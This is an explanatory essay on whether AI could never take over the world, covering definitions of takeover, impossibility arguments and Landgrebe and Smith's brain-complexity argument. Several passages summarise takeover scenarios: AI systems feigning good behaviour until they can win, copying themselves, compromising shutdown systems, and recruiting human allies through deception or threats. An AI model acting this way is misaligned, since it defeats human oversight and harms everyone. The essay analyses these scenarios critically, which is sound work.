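# Is there overwhelming evidence that AI systems will never be able to take over the world?

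## What does it mean to say that AI will never be able to take over the world?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will, and people can no longer reverse it. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI. Much of the debate has been about how likely a takeover is. Some people make the far stronger claim that AI will never be able to take over the world, just as nobody will ever be able to build a perpetual-motion machine.

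In September 2026 the subject reached the evening news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), reports all three statements and dismisses them as part of a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

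Some distinguished computer scientists hold views similar to Ball's. Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Forlini's 2026 Fortune article about him was headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul that October, LeCun said that an AI takeover of the world was only science fiction and that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence", the usual word for AI far beyond human ability, is "a science-fiction term", though he would not call the concept absurd.

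These people are disagreeing about different things. Some are talking about extinction, some about the next few years, and some about the systems now on sale. Hardly any of them has said that AI will never be able to take over the world.

### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He distinguishes three ways people might be disempowered. They might be dominated, meaning that AI systems hold illegitimate power over what they do. (A basketball coach also has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it.) They might be incapacitated, meaning that they can no longer get food and shelter or build decent lives. Or they might be disenfranchised, meaning that they lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.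 Disenfranchisement is the core of a takeover in the sense used here. Bales thinks that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain enormous power, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

The most familiar form of AI takeover is a sudden seizure of power. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) describes a literal defeat, after which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. In his scenario, companies install AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and the systems mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning, when they turn on people together. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that by the time anyone uncovered such a scheme, an AI system could have copied itself many times and compromised the systems that people had built to shut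 it down.

A takeover could also be slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because they need people. By its figures, labour has earned around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages and the spending power that came with them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and firms that insist on human judgement lose out to firms that don't. This could all happen without AI systems plotting it. People might stay comfortable but lose influence (relative disempowerment), or they might end up unable to afford necessities (absolute disempowerment). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes control being lost through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

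Not every loss of this kind is a takeover. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. If markets and power grids became so entangled that nobody directed them, humanity would have lost control, but no AI system would have taken over. The gradual scenario ends in a takeover only if AI systems end up making the decisions and people who want that power back can't get it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for what they leave out and observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technical progress.

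LeCun also argued in Seoul that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule humanity. If he is right about the pace, that counts against a sudden seizure of power but not against the slow form, since Kulveit and colleagues assume gradual progress.

In a third form of takeover, AI systems gain control with the help of human allies. Karnofsky imagines AI systems recruiting people through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property, and because all of it officially belongs to humans, the authorities have trouble seeing what it is for. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes gentler methods, in which AI systems might win public support by cultivating emotional attachment or persuade their developers to grant them more autonomy and resources. Allies can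 speed up a sudden takeover or make a slow one easier, so this form overlaps with both of the others.

People using AI to seize power is a different outcome from AI taking over. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how military or political leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them alone, so that a tiny group, or one person, could stage a coup without the support of other people. That would be terrible, but humans would still be in charge afterwards. Such a coup can be hard to distinguish from an AI takeover with human allies, and the useful test is whether the human at the top could still remove the AI systems.

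Takeover is also distinct from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, since humanity might permanently lose its influence but survive and even prosper. Extinction is also harder to bring about, because people live across the planet in very different circumstances, and some might survive almost anything. An argument that AI couldn't kill everyone therefore doesn't show that it couldn't take over. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), drawing on Bales, notes that many senses of disempowerment could fall well short of catastrophe.

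### "Never", "AI systems" and "able"

"Never" covers every future date, and very few of the statements in the 2026 debate make a claim that broad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, rejects a claim about the following four years. He could be right about that and AI could still take over later. People who fear takeover also pick dates. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live until then, but he says that his main arguments don't depend on any particular period.

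"AI systems" covers every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. The chatbots of 2026 run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text. Even an incurable flaw in language models might not apply to other designs. LeCun, for example, thinks that AI which relies on learned information doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system that predicts what comes next. Anyone who agrees with him has reason to doubt today's machines but also to expect different ones.

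The claim is also about AI systems in the plural, so showing that no single system could overpower humanity would not be enough to establish it. A hundred million systems working together might still be able to. Karnofsky roughly estimated how many copies could be run of the first AI system able to do the intellectual work of a person at a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky based the estimate on the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which offers a way to estimate the computing power needed to train and run such a system. Those requirements are uncertain, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact number of copies.

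"Able" refers to capacity, so a locksmith who would never rob anyone is still able to open your front door. Writers on both sides often conflate capacity with motive, but some separate them. Karnofsky sets aside whether AI systems would ever want to attack and asks only whether they would win. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, makes "capable of disempowering humanity" and "tries to disempower humanity" two premises, and needs both for his conclusion. Capacity does depend on circumstances, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a loss of control: the capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. Of these, only the capabilities and the opportunity bear on whether AI is able to take over.

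### "Not ruled out" and "likely"

The claim that AI will never be able to take over the world means that no possible AI system or group of systems could do so at any future date. It is false if even one possible system would have a workable route to lasting control at some date, even if no takeover has happened.

Someone who denies that AI will never be able to take over the world is claiming only that some AI system could, at some date, take over. A person can also decline to accept "never" on the weaker ground that nobody has yet ruled takeover out. Neither position implies a particular probability, so someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand and someone who puts it at one in two both reject "never".

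Carlsmith's argument shows how wide the space between the two is. He breaks the worry into six claims, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make plans, and that understand what power over people would bring them.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway.
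4. Some deployed systems seek power on a damaging scale, with losses of more than a trillion dollars.
5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six claims had an even chance of being true given the earlier ones. The probability that all six are true would then be $(1/2)^6$, or about 1.6%. An outcome with that probability is unlikely, but the probability is much too high to say it will never happen.

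Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has said that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of ifs, and that if any one of them fails, the apocalypse doesn't happen (quoted in Yampolskiy 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*). He is right about any single scenario, but his argument rules out all of them only if they share a step that cannot happen, or if each fails at some step of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but the other pathways still need examining. They are just as strict with people who fear takeover, arguing that evidence for one step doesn't support the whole pathway and that a possible scenario is not an established forecast.

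### Three ways to defend "never"

To defend the claim that AI will never be able to take over the world, someone needs to identify a barrier that blocks every route to a takeover. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is grave, collected dozens of sceptical objections, and many of them don't attempt this. For example, "too far" and "something else is more important" are arguments about what to work on first. The objections that address whether a takeover is possible place the barrier in the machine, in the world around it, or in motives and human control.

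One argument is that AI will never have the abilities a takeover needs. It usually concerns human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, which would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. In the best-known version, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that such a machine is impossible because no mathematical model can fully capture a system as complex as the brain. Even if this were proven, it would still have to be shown that a takeover requires human-level AI. Bales mentions that different systems, each better than people in its own field, might instead seize power by cooperating. Observation doesn't settle the matter quickly either, because researchers compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and a low score shows only what one system failed to do on one date.

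The argument about the world is that AI systems could not take over even if they had the relevant abilities. Software has no body and needs electricity, chips and factories, and the several billion people who control all of these might fight back. This argument clearly has some merit, and Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the risk seriously, also insist that intelligence is not the same as resources or coordination. But to support "never", the shortage of resources would have to be permanent, whatever people chose to give AI systems. In Karnofsky's default scenario, the owners of most robots, servers and weapons have already connected them to AI systems, so the systems don't need to capture them.

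The remaining argument is that AI systems won't want to take over, or that people won't let them. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) thinks that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if he is wrong, people could fight back with equally powerful AI systems. Other sceptics, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Yampolskiy's list includes two other familiar arguments, that an AI would seek control only if it were programmed to and that people can always turn it off.

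These are reasons to think that AI *will not* take over, but they don't show that it *cannot*. A machine that could seize power but has no interest in doing so is like the honest locksmith. Human control comes closer to showing that AI cannot take over, because a securely confined system lacks the opportunity whatever its abilities. But people could stop confining it, through carelessness or under pressure from competitors. Someone could also build a dangerous AI on purpose. Yampolskiy considers this the strongest argument against the sceptics, because one can explain away any particular accident but not a deliberate attempt to build such a system.

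For most practical purposes, a guarantee that AI will never take over the world would be as good as a guarantee that it never could, since few people would worry about an ability that was certain never to be used. But a guarantee that it never will would have to cover the motives of every future AI system, or the vigilance of everyone who ever runs one.

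## What kind of evidence can show that something is impossible?

The strongest evidence that something is impossible is a mathematical proof, followed in order by a conflict with a well-tested law of physics, a long record of failed attempts, and expert opinion. A proof applies to every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought of, while experts can judge only the cases they can imagine. People have drawn wrong conclusions from all four kinds of evidence, and their mistakes are similar in many ways.

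### Mathematical proof

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. Predicting which a program will do is called the halting problem, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that nobody can write a program that solves it for every program. According to the University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem*, mathematicians at the start of the 20th century expected to find tools for answering any question they could state in the language of logic, but Kurt Gödel had already shocked them in 1931 by proving that they couldn't.

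The usual modern version of Turing's proof starts with the assumption that someone has written the predicting program, H. That person could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When D receives its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will finish, and finishes if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

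The proof covers every program that anyone will ever write, and faster computers make no difference. But it rules out only a program that always answers and is always right. *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, explains that programmers can build useful prediction tools if they let the tools answer "unknown" in hard cases. An editorial about their work in *Communications of the ACM* recalls that unsolvability seemed "an insurmountable wall" to its writer as a graduate student, but many practical problems can still be solved.

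A proof can be correct without addressing the question people care about. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens of impossibility claims relevant to AI. They found that some of the theorems were too specific to apply widely or depended on unstated assumptions, and that several of the claims had no proof.

A proof can also have a bad premise. For many measurements, quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of the possible results, and some physicists suspected that particles have "hidden variables", unknown properties that settle every result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a famous proof that hidden variables could not underlie quantum mechanics. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) traces the problem to one of his four assumptions, that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even for quantities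 that nobody can measure together. The averages that quantum mechanics predicts obey this rule, but von Neumann also applied it, without good reason, to the supposed hidden states, where every quantity has a definite value.

Electron spin shows what goes wrong. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics treats the spin along the diagonal between two perpendicular directions as the sum of the spins along those directions, divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If a hidden state fixed all three values and obeyed von Neumann's rule, the diagonal spin would be $(\pm 1 \pm 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is either 0 or about ±1.41 and never ±1. Assuming the rule therefore already excludes hidden variables.

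The philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out the flaw in von Neumann's proof in 1935. Almost everyone ignored her and kept citing the proof for nearly thirty years, until the physicist John Bell found the flaw again in the mid-1960s (*Grete Hermann*, 2008). By then David Bohm had published a theory with hidden variables, in 1952. In *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, Dieks (2018) argues that von Neumann claimed only that any such theory must have a very different structure from quantum mechanics. Following an earlier paper, he also treats the disputed assumption as merely a definition. Mermin and Schack answer that another of the four assumptions already defines the sums in question, so this one is a real restriction, and they seem to be right. On either reading, the theorem does not exclude every hidden-variable theory.

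### Physical laws

Nobody can prove a law of physics the way Turing proved his theorem, because a law rests on observation, but a well-tested law can come close to the certainty of a proof. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy in an enormous range of experiments. The simplest kind of perpetual-motion machine would violate that law by doing work forever without a supply of energy. The law concerns only how much energy goes in and how much comes out, so a patent examiner can reject any such machine without studying its wheels and magnets.

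The law has also held when new discoveries seemed to violate it. Around 1900 physicists discovered radium, which gives off heat year after year with no visible source. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* that it seemed to "embody perpetual motion itself, almost". The heat turned out to come from inside the atom, and energy was conserved.

Newcomb himself used a physical law to argue against flying machines. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. So an inventor might build a machine the size of a watch that could carry a button, but each larger copy would fly worse, and one large enough for a person might not get off the ground. He saw the same pattern in nature, where fliers range from insects up to the condor, which is said to struggle into the air after a heavy meal.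 Newcomb concluded that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and he thought his demonstration was about as complete as any in physics could be.

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Newcomb's law was correct, and engineers still use it, but it compares two machines of the same design, and inventors could change the design. Alexander Graham Bell had made this point, and Newcomb agreed but still drew his sweeping conclusion. Newcomb had also calculated that a flat surface ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second, so by his own figures physics allowed human flight. The remaining obstacles were problems he couldn't see how to solve, such as how to land.

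He was more careful than his reputation suggests. He limited his claim to known materials and forces and allowed that the twentieth century might discover others, so he did not say that people would never fly.

### Repeated failure and expert opinion

In 1900 a sceptic could have pointed to long histories of failed flying machines and failed perpetual-motion machines. The two records looked much the same, but only perpetual motion was impossible. Repeated failure is some evidence that a task is impossible, especially if people have tried many different approaches. But we can't tell from failure alone whether a task is impossible or needs something not yet invented, such as a lighter engine. Newcomb observed that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover something their predecessors had no idea of. That exception matters a great deal for a claim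 about all of the future.

Expert opinion usually summarises the other kinds of evidence, so it is about as strong as the evidence it summarises. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes the report in The Times and defends him. Rutherford was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. He was right about protons because, as the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* explains, accelerating them took far more energy than the splitting atoms released.

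Leo Szilard, a refugee physicist in London, read the newspaper report and kept thinking about it. By his own account, he was waiting to cross a street when he thought of using neutrons instead. Neutrons have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could split more atoms, and the reaction would sustain itself without an accelerator. The first chain reaction ran on 2 December 1942.

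Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933), a short item in a New Zealand paper, reported Rutherford's remark without its context. It told readers that experiments had proved these hopes to be moonshine, and did not mention protons. Rutherford may not even have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford saw how neutrons might release the energy and played the prospect down because he feared the weapons that would follow.

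Experts can also use the same words for very different probabilities. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells an exchange in which the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions. Fermi answered "Nuts!", then explained that he meant there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote.

However, people retell these stories because the experts turned out to be wrong, so the stories are a selected sample. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, or solutions to three ancient geometry problems (squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle). It was right about all four, decades before anyone had proved the geometrical results or established the conservation of energy, but hardly anyone tells that story. Newcomb's mistake appears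 in *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website named after Bessler's wheel, a supposed perpetual-motion machine. People can say "They said flight was impossible too" in defence of any idea, good or bad. The famous failures show that a confident verdict of impossibility can be wrong, but to find out how often that happens, someone would have to collect the correct verdicts too.

### From "cannot yet" to "can never"

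Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, noticed that people who call something "impossible" may mean that someone has proved it from stated axioms, or they may mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy (2020) quotes this in *On Controllability of AI*, along with Yudkowsky's point that "you cannot do it" is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky was objecting to people who had declared safe AI impossible. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, and his argument needs the same scrutiny as an argument that AI can never take over.

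The two meanings correspond to present incapacity and principled impossibility. Present incapacity means that a given AI system cannot do something at the time it is tested, and researchers routinely establish this by running tests. Principled impossibility means that a barrier of logic, mathematics or physics would stop every AI system at every future date. Tests of individual systems won't establish principled impossibility, however many systems fail them.

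To conclude from the failures of today's systems that something is impossible, a researcher would have to find out why they fail and then show that every possible system must fail for the same reason. Proton beams wasted energy because nuclei repel protons, a problem that neutrons avoid. Conservation of energy, by contrast, rules out every perpetual-motion machine. Suppose that an AI system can't carry out a plan lasting several months. Its developers might be able to fix this by adding memory if it has too little, but they couldn't get around a theorem about all computation. Even with such a theorem, someone would still have to show that a takeover requires carrying out a plan that long.

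### What it means that no takeover has happened

AI has not taken over the world so far, which raises the question of how reassuring that should be. Surgeons face a similar question when they report a series of operations with no deaths. For such cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three: if an event has not happened in $n$ comparable trials, and $n$ is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

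The rule comes from a short calculation. If the event has probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would produce no events at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, and for large $n$ it is about $3/n$. So if 1,500 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. The result also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for reactions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long.

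Pierre-Simon Laplace had a different formula, the rule of succession. If an event has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, and you know nothing else about it except that it can either happen or not, the probability that it happens next time is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

For an event that has never happened in $n$ trials, the rule gives a probability of $1/(n+2)$, or about 1 in 1,500 for the drug. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. The rule assumes that the event can happen, so the probability it gives is never zero, however many trials pass without the event.

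Both rules need comparable trials, and today's AI systems are not a random sample of future ones. If you tested 10,000 five-year-olds and none of them could lift 100 kilograms, you could conclude from the rule of three that at most about 3 in 10,000 five-year-olds can, but you would learn nothing about what the same children could lift at twenty-five. Treating different systems as comparable trials can also produce alarming numbers. AI research got its name in 1956, and AI has not taken over in the 70 years since, so the rule of succession gives a 1 in 72 probability of a takeover in the following year. Nobody should believe this figure, because the computers of 1960 couldn't have taken over anything and their record is no guide to the systems of 2027.

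Sometimes similar events have already happened in nature without causing harm. When some people feared that a particle accelerator might create something that would destroy the Earth, physicists pointed to cosmic rays, which have been striking the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator can produce. The Moon's survival is good evidence because those collisions were at least as violent as the planned ones. There is no such record for AI, because nobody has observed systems more capable than any we might build running for a long time without taking over.

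Even the argument from cosmic rays had a gap, according to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008). If such collisions did destroy planets, the only observers left would be on planets that had survived by luck, and they too would see no past disaster on their own planet. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after an accelerator in New York had been running for five years in reliance on the flawed safety report. They corrected the calculation and still found a very low risk, below one in a trillion per year.

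### When the argument itself might be wrong

Ord and colleagues drew a general lesson from cases like this. When a report says that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. The argument might not be. Write $C$ for the catastrophe, $S$ for a sound argument and $F$ for a flawed one. Then

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(F)\,P(C \mid F).$$

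The report gives only $P(C \mid S)$. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The last term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times larger than the figure in the report. If the report says the catastrophe is impossible, $P(C \mid S)$ is zero and the last term is the whole probability of the catastrophe.

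One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many wrong papers are never retracted. The flaw may be in the arithmetic, the model or the background theory. The model was wrong in 1954, when American scientists left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their calculations for a bomb test and got 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. The background theory was wrong when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, instead of about 4.5 billion, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity was warming it.

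Very small probability estimates are especially suspect. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind that estimate must have been vastly greater.

Now suppose that someone publishes a proof that AI can never take over the world. You are 95% confident that the proof is sound, and if it is flawed you would put the chance that AI ever takes over at 10%. Then

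$$P(\text{takeover}) = 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005.$$

That leaves a 0.5% chance of takeover, or 1 in 200, even with a proof that it is impossible. This figure is a minimum, because the calculation assumes that a sound proof would cover every possible kind of takeover. The inputs are invented, and the result depends on them. Someone who put the chance of takeover at 1% if the proof failed would get 0.05%.

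Doubt about an argument can only raise an estimate that starts at zero, but it lowers one that starts near 100%, so anyone with an argument that takeover is certain should lower their estimate too.

Independent arguments can greatly reduce the doubt. If you had two unrelated proofs and trusted each of them 95%, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25%, and the chance of takeover would fall to 0.025%. Physicists used several arguments in this way when they assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and harmless cosmic-ray collisions would then be a good guide to what happens in the machine. If that was also wrong, any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still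 see. Multiplying the chances of error works only if the arguments don't share a weak premise.

The case against perpetual motion does well on this test because both numbers in the last term of the formula are tiny. Conservation of energy is very unlikely to be wrong, since many separate lines of evidence support it. And even if physicists found some exotic exception, it probably wouldn't give anyone a working machine.

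### How long "never" is

A chance that looks negligible for one year can become large over many. Suppose that the probability of an AI takeover were 0.1% in every year. Over a century the total would be about 10%, and over 1,000 years it would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

To keep the total chance of an AI takeover below 1% over 1,000 years, the yearly chance would have to stay below about 1 in 100,000. Over unlimited time, any constant yearly chance above zero makes a takeover nearly certain. A claim of "never" therefore requires a yearly chance of zero, or one that falls fast enough for the total to stay small. For example, if the chance began at 0.1% and halved every year, the total for all time would be about 0.2%.

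These figures are also invented, and the calculation applies only to some kinds of doubt. A proof that is sound this year will still be sound in a thousand years, so the 0.5% in the earlier example stays the same however far ahead we look. But if safety depends on a barrier that people have to maintain, such as guards, inspections or an agreement between governments, that barrier can fail in any year, so the total chance of failure grows over time.

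### A standard for arguments about AI takeover

Overwhelming evidence that AI will never be able to take over would leave an informed person with only a negligible doubt, as there is about perpetual motion. A 1-in-200 chance of permanently losing control of civilisation is not negligible. Few people would board a plane with those odds of crashing. An argument that takeover is impossible meets the standard if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

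1. Does it identify a specific barrier and explain why AI systems can't get past it?
2. Does the barrier apply to every possible AI design, and to many systems working together?
3. Will it hold at every future date, whatever people invent and whatever they hand over to AI?
4. Does it block every route to takeover, including a gradual one and one with human allies?
5. Have people who wanted to refute its premises tried hard and failed?
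6. If it turned out to be wrong, would other, independent barriers keep the remaining chance negligible?

One argument doesn't have to do all of this alone. Several could each block a different route, provided that together they leave none open.

This standard isn't unfairly high, because evidence can meet it without a theorem. Ordinary observation is enough to show that octopuses won't take over the world in the next thousand years. Octopuses will be much the same then as they are today, so their record so far is a fair sample, and nobody is spending billions of dollars to make them more capable. Observation would be enough for AI too if AI systems had stopped changing.

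Another version of the complaint is that if we can't ignore unproven dangers, we can't do anything at all. Ord and colleagues considered dropping a pencil, which nobody can completely prove won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of a way that it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two worries cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a huge disaster dictates every decision. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is about what to do, and its strength depends on how good those estimates are.

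The complaint is partly right, because people sensibly act on much weaker evidence than this every day. A government that thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely can decide to spend its money on other things without showing that takeover is impossible. Only someone who says "never" has to meet that standard. An argument that falls short of it may still be a good reason to think takeover unlikely, and its failure is not evidence that takeover is likely. Newcomb's worries about engine failure and landing didn't show that flight was impossible, but they were good reasons to expect, correctly, that the first aeroplanes would be dangerous.

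## Does the complexity of the human brain put equal machine intelligence out of reach?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the fullest case that the brain's complexity puts equal machine intelligence out of reach. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022), they argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They count a machine as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as people, or if it can cope about as well as people do with the problems of the human world. They say no machine will ever match even a crow's general intelligence.

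They are enthusiastic about AI for narrower jobs such as translation, and Landgrebe's company supplies software for insurance claims. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends it against newer objections.

### The argument step by step

In simplified form, the reasoning in the book runs as follows:

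1. Human-level AI would need technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system, meaning that it reproduces their behaviour.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system form a complex system.
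6. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.
7. A "Singularity", in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors and people lose control of the process, would at first depend on human help. Only a human-level AI could win that help and use it.
8. The Singularity is therefore impossible too, and machines will never rule the world.

If the premises are true, the conclusion about human-level AI follows. The argument could also support a claim of "never", because it applies one barrier to every kind of software, including kinds that nobody has invented. Landgrebe and Smith compare their conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual-motion machine. They mostly use "impossible" in the mathematical sense, as in the impossibility of solving the halting problem, and they distinguish this from being beyond today's technology. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written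 by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that he and Landgrebe did not expect one.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith divide systems into "logic systems" and complex systems. Equations can capture what a logic system does, such as a controlled nuclear reactor. A complex system obeys the laws of physics just as strictly, but Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can use those laws to work out its behaviour.

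In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, from 2023, the philosopher Jonathan Simon summarises the seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. A complex system gains and loses parts over time, and its parts do different jobs and interact in different ways. All four fundamental forces of physics are at work in it. Averages don't reveal the path it will take. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and the boundary between it and its surroundings keeps moving. It is also chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one. Simon gives the weather and the stock market as examples. He isn't sure that the brain has all seven features, since researchers still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is.

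William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who is a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, found a problem in the definition of a complex system. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the book's statement that complex systems cannot be modelled in a way that gives reliable predictions for technology. If that is part of what "complex" means, then complex systems can't be modelled this way by definition, and calling the brain complex assumes what the argument has to show. The seven features avoid this circularity, because researchers can check for them without assuming that the brain can't be modelled. Landgrebe and Smith then need to show that a system with these features can never be modelled well enough.

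### Ergodicity

Their 2026 paper concentrates on one of the seven features, the failure of averages, which mathematicians call non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one example for a long time gives the same average as looking at every possible example at once. Think of a sealed bottle of water at rest. One molecule, followed for long enough, spends equal time in every part of the bottle, and at any one moment the molecules are also spread evenly through it. For a quantity $X$ that changes over time, ergodicity means that, as the length of time $t$ grows without limit,

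$$\frac{1}{t}\int_0^{t} X(s)\,ds \;\longrightarrow\; \langle X\rangle.$$

The left side is the average over time in a single history, and $\langle X\rangle$ is the average over all possible histories.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round you toss a fair coin. Heads multiplies your wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is

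$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05,$$

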